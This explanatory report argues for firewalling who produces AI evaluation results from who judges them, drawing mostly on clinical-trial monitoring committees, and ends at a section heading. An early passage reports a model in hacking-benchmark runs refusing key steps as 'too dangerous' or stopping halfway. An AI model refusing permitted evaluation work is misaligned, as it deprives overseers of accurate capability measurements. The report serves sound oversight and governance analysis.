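# Separating those who produce AI evaluation results from those who judge them

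## What does it mean to separate producing results from judging them?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and someone then decides whether a model is safe enough to use or release. The people who decide mostly work from a report, usually written by colleagues at the same company who may be working towards the same release date. Separating producing results from judging them means ensuring that nobody with an interest in a particular decision controls the evidence behind it.

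Many drug trials separate producing results from judging them. An outside statistician gives interim results directly to a committee of independent experts, and the company paying for the trial does not see or edit what the committee reads. This barrier is usually called a firewall, meaning rules and access controls that stop data or influence from passing between two groups. Whether AI developers could build something similar depends on what a firewall is for.

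### Evaluations and their logs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it. This report is about tests of models, most of which concern either capability or behaviour. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone is trying to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a server or help an amateur make a weapon. A behaviour evaluation measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or lies about its work.

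The biological-weapons tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, are capability evaluations. They cover five stages of making a weapon, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Subject experts developed the tests, and some questions concern laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The results help show whether a model has reached a threshold that OpenAI defined in advance. A model counts as "High" capability if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

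A low score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation. OpenAI's policy is to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Even then, the company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. So the score depends partly on how hard the staff tried, which readers can't tell from the score alone.

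The evidence of how hard they tried is in the evaluation log, or transcript, the full record of a test run: prompts, model outputs, reasoning text where available, tool calls, errors and scores. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also include timestamps and the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model used. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose open-source software, Inspect, writes a log for every task it runs. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains that a log contains many samples, each an attempt at one problem, and that each sample contains many messages and events.

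Whole logs can run to several gigabytes, so UK AISI's *Log Files*, another page of the Inspect manual, describes ways to read only part of one. A reader can open just the header, which has the settings and overall scores but no samples, or a short summary of each sample with its input, target answer, error status and score. The page also explains how to change a score after the run, for example because the automatic grader had a bug. The editing function keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. This history is stored with the sample, so a person who has only the header does not see it. A log is an ordinary file, so Inspect can also load it, alter it and save it again.

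### From test design to decision

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, staff begin with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. They write or adopt tests for that capability and set "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that would suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Then they run and score the tests.

Running and scoring an evaluation may not be enough to establish a result, as a case described by Dubois and colleagues shows. They ran a model on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Ten runs of each puzzle gave 400 samples, and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per sample, the whole evaluation could have produced a billion tokens. Scoring was simple because it only checked whether the model had submitted the right text. The scores were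 unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring samples, they found that in several the model had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these refusals and missed others. The score was meant to measure hacking ability, but it also reflected the model's reluctance to an unknown extent.

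Analysis is therefore a separate step, in which someone decides whether a surprising score deserves a closer look, which samples to read, and which runs to exclude as incomplete.

OpenAI staff then compile the results, and any observations they think noteworthy for interpreting them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper testing. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A document like the Capabilities Report, in which staff select, analyse and interpret results for decision-makers, is a summary report. A panel like the Safety Advisory Group is a review body. What the review body learns from the summary report depends on what staff thought was noteworthy.

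### How a randomised trial works

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. *The effect of preoperative stellate ganglion block on postoperative delirium*, a protocol from 2026, describes a trial that tests whether numbing a cluster of nerves in the neck before surgery protects elderly cancer patients from delirium afterwards. One group gets the real procedure and the other a sham. The trial is double-blind, so neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who got which. If they knew, their hopes or suspicions could affect the results.

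The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution that starts it and takes responsibility for it. In a long or risky trial, the sponsor often plans an interim analysis, which examines the results before the trial is finished. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the main reasons for stopping enrolment early: the treatment is hurting people, it is plainly working, or the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that it works. Waiting for the end can be indefensible, as in a trial that Ellenberg (2012) imagines in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other, where many of the 200 might have lived if somebody had acted sooner. But early results can mislead, because differences between groups are unstable at the start, and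 a researcher who looks often enough has a good chance of seeing a benefit that isn't there.

Anyone who checks a trial's results while it is running needs unblinded data, which show which treatment each patient or group received. FDA counts data as unblinded even when the groups are labelled only A and B, because people can still see that one group is doing better. A data monitoring committee of independent experts reviews the results by treatment group and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. In the delirium trial, the interim analysis takes place once half the patients, about 87, have enrolled. A statistician with no conflict of interest uses the unblinded data to compare the groups for complications and for delirium in the first three days after surgery, and reports only to the committee.

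The idea goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended formal committees of this kind. According to the FDA, they reasoned that someone had to monitor the accumulating results to protect patients, and that no one could expect the people designing and running the trial to be fully objective about those results.

### Two jobs for a firewall

Restricting access to a trial's unblinded data serves two purposes. The better known is to keep results from people who could alter the study once they knew them. Ellenberg gives the example of a trial of a drug for heart failure. Midway through, another study reports that a similar drug saves lives but does little for heart failure, and the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome instead. The statistician who takes part in that decision has already seen interim results that strongly favour the change.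 Nobody can tell afterwards whether the statistician would have subtly discouraged the change if the results had not favoured it, and that doubt damages the trial. The rule is therefore that people who make decisions about a trial's design should not know its interim results.

The other job is unfiltered delivery, which means keeping people with a stake in the outcome from choosing what the judges see. Suppose the sponsor of that heart trial prepared the report for the committee itself, and left out a table of strokes because the numbers were small and the analysis looked immature. Every patient still got the right treatment, and every record is still accurate. But the committee is now judging the drug on evidence chosen by an interested party, and it may never notice that a table is missing.

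FDA gives two reasons for keeping a clinical trial's data monitoring committee independent of the sponsor, but does not distinguish between them. Independence keeps the sponsor's interests from influencing the committee. It also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside information, because a sponsor that has not seen the trial's results cannot be basing the change on them. Trials have little need to separate these two purposes, since a single statistician kept apart from the sponsor serves both, which may be why readers confuse them.

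In other settings, it is easy to have either concealment or separation without the other. A company could swear its own statistician to secrecy and have that employee write the committee's report. The results would stay concealed, but someone on the company's payroll would still choose the tables. An AI developer could also send every evaluation log to its review body and, at the same time, to its launch team, the staff responsible for getting the model released on a given date. Nothing would be secret, but the launch team would have no say in what the reviewers see.

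The case for a firewall in AI evaluation rests mainly on unfiltered delivery, which means that engineers don't decide which of a model's failures the review body sees. Engineers can still see all the failures, as they must in order to fix them. The objection that a firewall would prevent this confuses unfiltered delivery with concealing results from engineers.

Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in developers that pursue capability, speed and market position while also judging the risks of their own systems. This includes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet deployment dates. Narrowing the scope matters because it can select the results long before anyone writes a report, and if nobody runs a test, there is no log of it to deliver.

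### People, reporting lines and organisations

How much distance is enough? Safety engineers have a graded answer. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted it for computer-controlled mining equipment from an international standard, IEC 61508. Where a failure would cause only minor injury, they recommend an assessor who had no part in the work. Where it could cause serious injury, a separate department is also among their recommendations. Where it could threaten lives, they advise against relying on an independent person and recommend a separate department or a third party. (Their third party need not be another company. A division or subsidiary qualifies if it has its own management and resources.)

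The same scale applies to AI evaluation. Those who produce results and those who judge them can be different people, have different reporting lines, or work for different organisations. Each level of separation is possible at every step of an evaluation, though what it means in practice varies by step.

| Step | Different people | Different reporting lines | Different organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
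| Design and thresholds | A colleague outside the test team reviews the plan | A team outside the launch team's chain of command picks the tests | Outside assessors choose their own tests |
| Running and elicitation | A second tester repeats some runs | The testers' manager has no release date to meet | Outside assessors run the model themselves |
| Scoring | Someone who did not build the test regrades samples | Graders answer to a separate manager | Outside graders work from the logs |
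| Analysis and write-up | A second analyst reads the logs | The report's author answers to the review body | An outside group writes the report |
| Judgement | Reviewers took no part in the tests | Reviewers answer to the board | An outside committee advises, or a regulator decides |

Having different people produce and judge the results is easy to arrange but provides only weak separation. A colleague who regrades samples will catch honest mistakes. But if both graders report to a manager with a launch date to meet, the colleague has a strong incentive to let an awkward result pass.

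A separate reporting line removes the shared manager. NASA checks its software this way, through a programme of independent verification and validation (IV&V). NASA's *IV&V Overview* explains that the checking team chooses which parts of the software to test, how and when. A directorate outside the project funds the programme, though projects may also pay for services directly. The separation therefore begins at the design step and stays within one agency.

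The sponsor of a clinical trial is responsible for it and makes the final decision on stopping it, but an outsider does the interim analysis and reports on it. A 2022 systematic review, *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, found broad agreement that independent statisticians should do this work. They are usually the only people able to link the treatment codes to the trial database, and ideally the sponsor does not employ them. Leaving the design with the sponsor is tolerable partly because the plan is set in advance. The FDA wants the data monitoring committee's charter in place before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. OpenAI's preset thresholds provide a little of the same protection.

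However, an outside organisation isn't automatically independent. Outside testing of AI models typically happens when the developer opts in or pays, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the developer controls the terms either way. There is also little consensus on protocols, scope or how to disclose the results, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose terms for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with agreed access to its systems, staff and records. The company could redact sensitive material before publication, but the evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would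 therefore control the write-up, the step at which a trial brings in its statistician.

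## How does a clinical trial get unblinded data to its monitoring committee without passing through the sponsor?

The sponsor of a drug trial usually has nearly all of the patients' data, but it lacks the randomisation list, which shows who got which treatment. An outside group, the statistical data analysis centre, has both. It combines them to work out how each treatment group is doing, and reports to the data monitoring committee.

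Fisher, Roecker and DeMets (2001), in *The Role of an Independent Statistical Analysis Center*, describe the arrangement in detail. All three worked at such a centre, at the University of Wisconsin, and they drew on seven trials they had handled for industry. This is who sees what in a double-blind trial run their way:

| Stage | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital forms | One hospital's patients, without their treatments | That hospital and the data managers |
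| Trial database | All patients, without their treatments | The data managers, the sponsor and the analysis centre |
| Randomisation list | Each patient's treatment | Whoever assigns the treatments, and the analysis centre |
| Closed report | Results by treatment group | The analysis centre and the committee |
| Open report | Results for all patients together | The centre, the committee, the sponsor and the trial's leaders |
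| Recommendation | Advice to continue, change or stop | The centre, the committee and the sponsor, which can pass it on |

### From the hospital to the analysis centre

Staff at each hospital record what happens to their patients on standard forms and send these to a data management centre, which is either part of the sponsor or a contractor. The data managers check the forms, request missing answers and build the trial database without knowing which treatment each patient received. From time to time they send a copy of the database to the analysis centre.

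The copy without treatment codes may well go through the sponsor. This does limited harm because the sponsor can't tell from it which group is doing better. A company that wanted to hide a death would not know whether the patient had taken its drug or the placebo. This protection is weaker if the drug has side effects that reveal who is taking it. The randomisation list is sent separately. Fisher and colleagues want the analysis centre to receive it once, before the trial starts, so that nobody has to send treatment codes while results are coming in.

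They also want the centre to check a few key facts for itself, because the sponsor may be running the database. In one of their trials, hospitals enrolled patients through an automated telephone system, and the independent contractor running it sent the enrolment data straight to the centre. In several others, the investigators faxed certain forms to the centre as well as to the data managers. These forms recorded each patient's randomisation and primary endpoint, the main outcome the trial was designed to measure. The centre could compare them with the database and report any discrepancies. It could also process these few forms quickly, which gave the committee more up-to-date figures.

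Data on serious adverse events, such as deaths and emergency admissions, often reach the centre by a second route. The sponsor has to report some of these events to regulators quickly, so it may keep them in a separate database and send the centre a copy. Merging the two databases mid-trial is difficult, and the centre usually reports the data from each in a separate section.

Having the data early was useful in a trial of DCLHb, a haemoglobin solution for severely injured patients in shock. Before the first planned interim analysis, with very little data, the centre noticed more deaths among patients who had received DCLHb and told the committee, without depending on the sponsor to raise the alarm. The committee asked the sponsor for more data. Within 72 hours the sponsor had contacted every hospital, and its contractor had entered the new data and forwarded them to the centre. Enrolment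 stopped 24 days later.

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by Duke University and FDA, recommends in *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025) that, as a general rule, the committee and the analysis centre have access to all accumulating data by treatment group from the start of the trial. It also recommends that the data reach the centre on a regular schedule, not only when a committee meeting is due.

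It is as important for the centre to have all the data as to have them from the start. Some centres get only the data they need for the tables in the original plan. If the committee then has a new question, the centre must go back to the sponsor, and the request can reveal what the committee is worried about. A request for liver tests, for instance, suggests a liver problem. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, therefore say that the centre should routinely have all the trial data and should not need the sponsor's permission to add an analysis. Their recommendations came from a meeting of experts from universities, industry and government.

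### Open and closed reports

The centre produces two versions of each report. The open report pools all the patients and covers matters such as recruitment, dropouts and late data, which the sponsor needs to know about to run the trial. The closed report compares the treatment groups on deaths, other adverse events and the main outcomes. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) warns that even pooled figures on safety and benefit can be informative, and recommends limiting them to people who need them to do their jobs.

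Closed reports often call the groups A and B, and the centre sends the key separately so that a lost copy of the report doesn't reveal which is which. FDA thinks the committee should have the key, though some people have argued that members would be more objective without it. A committee needs less evidence to stop a trial for apparent harm than for apparent benefit, so it can't judge a difference between A and B without knowing which group got the new drug. Fleming and colleagues call blinding the committee counterproductive and possibly dangerous to patients.

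Fisher and colleagues want the centre to tell the committee very little about what the results mean and to supply "impartial data analyses, not conclusions". Their own reports consisted mostly of charts, each with a table of detailed counts behind it and a caption giving the source and date of the data.

Even so, the centre has to decide what to put first, because a firewall is little use if the committee can't find the important table. According to Fleming and colleagues, some committees get a dozen tables and others get thousands of pages. They recommend a concise report with the supporting tables in an appendix.

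### The meeting and the recommendation

Members get the closed report about a week before they meet. The meeting has an open session, in which the sponsor and the trial's leaders can discuss recruitment, data quality and relevant outside research with the committee. Only the members and the centre's staff attend the closed session, where someone from the centre usually presents the results. Fleming and colleagues prefer to hold a closed session first, because it makes clear that the committee is in charge of the meeting and lets members work out what to ask before the sponsor comes in.

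Sponsors have sometimes attended closed sessions. A speaker at a public FDA meeting in 2001 described a trial in which the company's vice-president for research attended one and the company then revised its analysis plan. If a sponsor insists on attending, FDA recommends that the committee be able to continue in an "executive" session with nobody else present.

In the procedure Fisher and colleagues describe, the centre's staff keep the printed reports secure by collecting them at the end of the meeting and searching the room for anything left behind.

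The committee then writes to the sponsor or to the steering committee, the group of investigators and others who lead the trial. The letter should reveal as little as possible about the results. One sentence is enough if nothing needs to change. If something does, FDA's 2024 draft suggests including only the data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision.

CTTI adds that the letter should go to people with the authority to act on it, not to those running the trial day to day. If the sponsor disagrees and the two sides can't resolve it, the sponsor decides. CTTI recommends that the sponsor then send the committee's written recommendation, along with its own decision and reasons, to regulators and to the ethics boards that approved the trial, which can act independently.

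Regulators don't normally see the interim results either. RECOVERY was a large trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, and its protocol kept interim outcomes from the steering committee, staff and funders. On several occasions the UK medicines regulator asked the monitoring committee to either suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded figures on deaths. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* explains that the committee had a principle of not disclosing such analyses to regulators. One reason was that regulators can judge a finished trial more objectively if they had no part in monitoring it.

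### What the charter and the plans settle in advance

The committee works under a charter, a written agreement with the sponsor that covers who may attend each session, who may see interim data, how often the committee meets and how it makes recommendations. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the analysis centre write the first draft, the sponsor review it and the committee approve it. They also want the sponsor to make its views on stopping early clear before the committee has seen any data, because any such statement afterwards could look like pressure.

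A statistical monitoring plan sets boundaries for how large a benefit must be at each interim analysis to justify stopping the trial. These boundaries guard against false positives from repeated looks at the data. According to FDA, a committee usually recommends stopping when the results cross a boundary, but it doesn't have to. It might recommend continuing if, for example, the drug clearly works but a new safety problem is just emerging.

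Agreeing on these rules can be hard. In EXCITE, a trial of a drug meant to prevent blood clots, the primary outcome combined deaths with serious illness. Regulators suggested that the trial shouldn't stop early for benefit unless deaths alone had also fallen significantly. Fisher and colleagues report a concern that the committee might have to continue the trial despite a compelling primary result, because the fall in deaths, though consistent, was not yet statistically significant. Another concern was that the committee might stop the trial because of a secondary outcome while the primary one remained unclear. The parties eventually added a second primary outcome and wrote monitoring guidelines for both.

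The centre also drafts an interim analysis plan, which lists the tables and charts for each report. The plan can specify where the data for each one come from, which patients to include and whether to show the groups separately. The sponsor's statistician and the committee both review the plan, so the sponsor has a say in what the committee will see before there are any results to hide.

The sponsor's statisticians can help build the tables. PHUSE's *Roles of Statisticians in Data Safety Monitoring Boards* outlines a procedure in which the trial statistician's tables are fully checked with dummy randomisation codes, and the independent statistician then produces them again with the real ones. The committee benefits from the trial statistician's knowledge of the study, and no results go back to the trial statistician.

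The committee can ask for more than the plan specifies. FDA's 2024 draft says the committee may request analyses outside the statistical plan the sponsor filed with the agency, for example to assess whether the trial still has much chance of succeeding. CTTI would let the committee request extra analyses and unscheduled meetings without notifying the sponsor, and look at data that hasn't been cleaned yet. But both say that members who have seen unblinded results should have no role in redesigning the trial.

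A badly written charter can take away much of this freedom and limit the evidence the committee will see, all before the trial begins. Fleming and colleagues complain that charters have become longer and more legalistic. Some cap the number of meetings, restrict the format and content of reports, or limit the committee to safety data, although members can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing the benefit.

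### How analysis moved outside the sponsor

The analysis centre was originally part of a single coordinating centre, often in a university biostatistics department, that both collected and analysed the data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted this model after the 1967 report on monitoring committees. The funder was a government agency, and both jobs were already done outside any drug company.

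As companies took over more of the funding of large trials, they wanted to keep control of data management, because they had to collect data in a way that satisfied regulators and fitted with the rest of their application to sell the drug. The coordinating centre's work was therefore split between the sponsor or its contractor, which managed the data, and an independent centre, which analysed it. Fisher and colleagues call this the "industry-modified" NIH model. As far as they know, the first trial to use it was MIAMI, which gave the drug metoprolol to heart attack patients.

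The split also suited the doctors who ran the trials. When a drug fails, its maker tends to move its statisticians to more promising work, and academic investigators who want to publish the results struggle to get help. Statisticians at an outside centre can help because they already know the data and have working programs to analyse them.

The Wisconsin centre did much to establish the model, starting with heart failure trials such as PROMISE, whose results were published in 1991. In his conference slides, *The Independent Statistician Model* (2017), DeMets declares a conflict of interest because he helped develop and promote the idea. He and Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, also published an article on the role in 2004. The most detailed descriptions of the model therefore come from people who built it or argued for it, so they are good evidence of how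 it works but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

### Why the sponsor keeps a second statistician

A sponsor needs statistical advice throughout a trial. If fewer patients than expected are having heart attacks, for example, somebody has to work out how many more to enrol. That adviser shouldn't know which group is doing better, but whoever reports to the committee has to. At a public meeting on FDA's draft guidance in November 2001, Fleming suggested that a blinded statistician advise the sponsor on design and a separate, unblinded one report to the committee. The committee's own members also include a statistician, who judges the report but doesn't prepare it.

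Traditionally, according to FDA's 2006 guidance, the primary trial statistician, who helps to design and manage the trial, also carried out the interim analyses. Nobody knows the trial better, but this statistician then helps to decide on changes to the trial while knowing the interim results, as in Ellenberg's heart failure example. Even a statistician who says nothing about the results may reveal them through a facial expression. If the statistician is also the sponsor's employee, the company may face a very expensive decision while one of its employees knows the interim results.

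FDA concludes in the guidance that the best way to protect a trial's integrity may be for the statistician who prepares the unblinded data to be outside the sponsor and take no part in discussions about changing the design. It considers this especially important in trials meant to give definitive evidence that a treatment works. But it also allows the primary statistician to do the interim analysis and then withdraw from managing the trial, or a sponsor's employee to do it if the company has secure, documented procedures to keep the results from everyone else there. FDA also acknowledges that the traditional arrangement has mostly worked well, since trials don't often need to change their design partway through.

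By 2024 it had become usual, according to the FDA's draft guidance, for an independent statistician to do the analyses and to be "clearly firewalled", with no role in changing how the trial runs. The FDA says trial integrity is best protected when the statistician is independent of both the sponsor and the committee. It repeats the old worry that an outsider may not know the trial well enough, and asks that the statistician have enough time and access to the data to answer the committee's questions.

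Nearly all of this reasoning is about keeping unblinded data concealed. FDA says much less about the risk that a statistician might leave something out of the committee's report. Fleming and colleagues come closer to addressing that risk. They say the centre's core responsibilities include resisting pressure to perform biased analyses, such as one that counts only the patients who followed their treatment as instructed.

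The 2024 draft had not become final by December 2026, so the 2006 guidance is still current. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an article by Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors, also notes that the draft is not in effect. Both guidance documents are recommendations, and a sponsor can choose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA's regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, as the DCLHb trial did.

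### Who pays the analysis centre

The sponsor usually pays the statistical centre that prepares the unblinded data for the committee. In the model Fisher and colleagues describe, the sponsor contracts with the centre and also covers the committee's meeting costs. The Statistical Data Analysis Center's *Research Portfolio* (2015), a list of the Wisconsin centre's completed trials, marks PEGASUS-TIMI, a large trial of the blood-thinning drug ticagrelor, as industry sponsored. FDA acknowledges that an outside statistician under contract to a sponsor may not be entirely free of the pressures that the sponsor's own employees face.

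The contract can solve much of this problem. It can set out the centre's duties before there are any results, and Fleming and colleagues want the original budget to include money for unplanned analyses. Otherwise, a request for more funds would reveal the committee's question to the sponsor. Fisher and colleagues would also let the committee's chair or the centre arrange an emergency meeting without telling the sponsor, and have the sponsor reimburse them.

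Fisher and colleagues recommend that committee members receive a standard fee and disclose their outside interests every year. Members should not own shares in the sponsor or do paid consulting for it on the treatment being tested. Fleming and colleagues suggest that the steering committee's academic leaders could recruit the members and the analysis centre could pay them. The sponsor would then not recruit or pay members directly, although it would still provide the money.

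Hiring one firm both to run the trial and to analyse it also creates a conflict of interest, because the firm loses the remaining work if its report persuades the committee to stop the trial. Fleming and colleagues don't rule out this arrangement, but they say committees should be aware of the conflict. They care more about whether the statistician knows the trial well and has the experience to report on it.

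After the trial, FDA may also ask for the committee's meeting records and the electronic data behind each interim analysis, and it advises sponsors to keep those data. FDA could therefore discover that a centre had left out an important result.

A centre may still want the sponsor's next contract, but the sponsor also has reasons to want an independent report. FDA points out that independent monitoring makes a trial's conclusions more credible. It may also help a company avoid trouble with securities law, since executives who haven't seen the interim results can't trade on them.

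## Has the trial firewall worked, and what do statisticians dispute about it?

A trial firewall can fail when the sponsor influences what the monitoring committee sees, or when the committee's confidential results reach people who shouldn't have them. There are clear cases of leaks, and of companies giving the public a more favorable picture than their committees had. Evidence that a sponsor removed material from the committee's own report is much harder to find, which may mean that it rarely happens or that nobody notices.

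### VIGOR: an employee who knew the results

In early 1999 Merck began VIGOR, a trial in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx did less damage to the stomach and gut than an older one, naproxen. The patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

Deborah Shapiro, a Merck statistician, knew the interim results. In *Deposition Testimony of Deborah Shapiro*, an excerpt published by Kline & Specter, a law firm acting against Merck, she testifies that only she and the monitoring board knew the treatment groups during the trial. She reportedly also prepared the board's interim reports, though she does not say so in this excerpt.

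While VIGOR was running, Merck shortened the list of medical events it sent to an expert panel to judge whether each involved a blood clot. A December 1999 document shows 21 kinds of event crossed out, by the opposing lawyer's count, including congestive heart failure. Merck said these events were unlikely to be clots in themselves. Shapiro testified that the change covered all the company's trials of such drugs, and that it had nothing to do with VIGOR's results, which nobody else at Merck knew.

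That may well be true, but a colleague of the people making the change knew the results, and outsiders have only Merck's word that she didn't influence it. An outside statistician is supposed to remove that doubt.

Nothing in Shapiro's testimony suggests that she kept data from the board. The board's membership may have been a bigger problem, and an independent statistician would not have fixed it. Merck's lawyer, Ted Mayer, described the board in a letter to the *BMJ* replying to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007), who had all worked as consultants for people suing Merck. Mayer wrote that the board consisted of outside rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, which he called a fitting line-up for a trial about the gut. It had no cardiologist to judge a risk to the heart. The chair also had significant financial ties to Merck, and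 Ellenberg thinks this surely added to suspicions that he had not examined the safety data as rigorously as he might have.

The best-known complaint about selective reporting in VIGOR is that the published article's cutoff date excluded some later data. The *New England Journal of Medicine* eventually published an "expression of concern" about this. Mayer replied that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA hearing in February 2001. Whoever is right, the complaint is about what doctors read after the trial, which a firewall around the monitoring board does not cover.

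### LIGHT: a favourable quarter of the data

LIGHT tested whether a diet pill combining naltrexone and bupropion raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. As Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) explain in *Data Monitoring Committees: Current issues*, the trial enrolled about 9,000 overweight or obese people and was meant to continue until 378 of them had suffered one of these events. The FDA was willing to consider approving the drug after about a quarter of the events, if the data ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue, still blinded, to test whether the data also ruled out a 40% increase.

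This plan required an exception to the firewall, because somebody at the company had to send the early results to FDA. A data access plan limited access to these results to a small "unblinded team" that promised to keep them confidential. The early results were good and FDA approved the drug, but the agency objected when it learned that more than 100 people, including the company's board of directors, had seen them.

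The next batch of data suggested the opposite. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 means events happened at a lower rate on the drug than on placebo.

| Period | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trial, to November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter, to March 2015 | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The monitoring committee reviewed the first two quarters of the data together in March 2015. The combined data had not crossed the boundary for benefit or harm, so the committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the results confidential. On the same day, the company published the first quarter's results in a securities filing about a patent that claimed a positive effect on cardiovascular outcomes. The trial's steering committee then recommended ending the trial, and the company agreed. With only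 243 of the planned 378 events and a breach of confidentiality partway through, LIGHT could not reliably rule out the 40% increase. The company would have to run another trial to do that.

LIGHT is therefore strong evidence that leaks do damage. It also shows how early results mislead, since the apparent reduction in risk shrank from 41% to 5% by the end of the trial. When Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets counted deaths from all causes along with strokes and heart attacks, the advantage disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 1.02.

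But there is no sign that the company filtered what the committee saw. The committee had both quarters and could see that the first, which was all the public had, was unrepresentative.

### AstraZeneca: a board that objected in public

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in its US trial, based on 141 cases. Early the next morning, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) said in a statement that the trial's monitoring board had raised a concern with NIAID, another government agency and the company. The board thought AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, which could have given an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked.

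AstraZeneca explained that the figures came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. On 25 March it published an updated result of 76%, based on 190 cases. The difference was small, and the vaccine still worked well. The board was alarmed because the company had announced older figures when newer ones existed.

The interim analysis was due to be published, so this wasn't a leak, and AstraZeneca hadn't kept anything from the board. The board could object because it had more recent data than the company had announced. If it had relied on the announcement, it would have had nothing to compare with the 79%.

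The board in AstraZeneca's trial could also take its concerns to a government institute, which acted within a day. In many company trials, members' contracts bind them to confidentiality long after the trial ends, and speaking out could expose them to a lawsuit. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets suggest appointing a mediator for cases in which a committee thinks the sponsor is misleading the public. The mediator would hear both sides and give an opinion on what the public should be told. The institute was able to play a similar part in AstraZeneca's trial.

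### Mistakes made inside the firewall

A firewall that keeps the sponsor out does not guarantee that the committee gets a usable report. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms. Its statistical centre, apparently to keep the committee objective, labelled the groups A and B and did not reveal which was which until there had been 33 sudden deaths in one group and 9 in the other. Total deaths were 56 and 22. When the committee learned that the group with more deaths was taking the drugs, it promptly recommended stopping. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets believe the coding may have delayed that decision.

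They also mention two trials, one in acute care and one in cancer, in which the report had the treatment codes reversed, so the drug's benefits would have looked like harms and its harms like benefits. Both committees noticed because they had all the data and could see that the pattern of side effects, outcomes and patients stopping treatment made no sense. A committee that received only a short safety summary might have missed the mistake.

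### The argument for an outsider

Errors like these are central to a long dispute about who should prepare the committee's report. In its 2001 draft guidance, FDA preferred a statistician from outside the sponsor. At FDA's public meeting that November, the ethicist LeRoy Walters argued that the draft did not go far enough. He said a committee might meet two to four times a year, but the statisticians work with the data every day, so he thought everything FDA had written about the committee's independence should apply equally to them. He said every monitoring committee should have an independent statistician or statistical centre.

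Jay Siegel of FDA said that without that separation, companies' unblinded statisticians attended meetings of the drug's project team and reviewed protocol amendments, where even their silence could reveal information.

Some companies have tried to solve this with an internal firewall, as DeMets, Califf and colleagues (2004) describe in *Issues in regulatory guidelines for data monitoring committees*. One company statistician helps run the trial and another, sworn to secrecy, reports to the committee. In OPTIMAAL and ELITE II, two trials of the heart drug losartan, a company statistician did the interim analysis. The weakness is that colleagues can see when the second statistician has a run of unscheduled meetings or a sudden burst of analysis, which suggests that something is happening in the trial. DeMets and colleagues, who included people from drug companies, universities, the FDA and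 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), add that little had been written about what makes an internal firewall adequate.

Opponents replied that outsiders have interests too. Robert Temple of the FDA told the 2001 meeting that outside statistical centres varied considerably and that some were really advocates for the sponsor. One speaker thought a tenured academic would at least appear less conflicted than a private contractor. Another answered that many people at universities lose their pay when a contract ends.

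Rick Ferris of the National Eye Institute accepted that "a lot of mischief can happen between the data and the data monitoring committee", but he thought a ban on companies analysing their own trials would go too far. He argued that sceptics would demand the data and repeat the analysis, and that fudging would eventually hurt everybody, including the company. This argument is reasonable for final results but weaker for interim reports, because patients may be harmed long before a sceptic sees the data.

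### The argument for someone close to the trial

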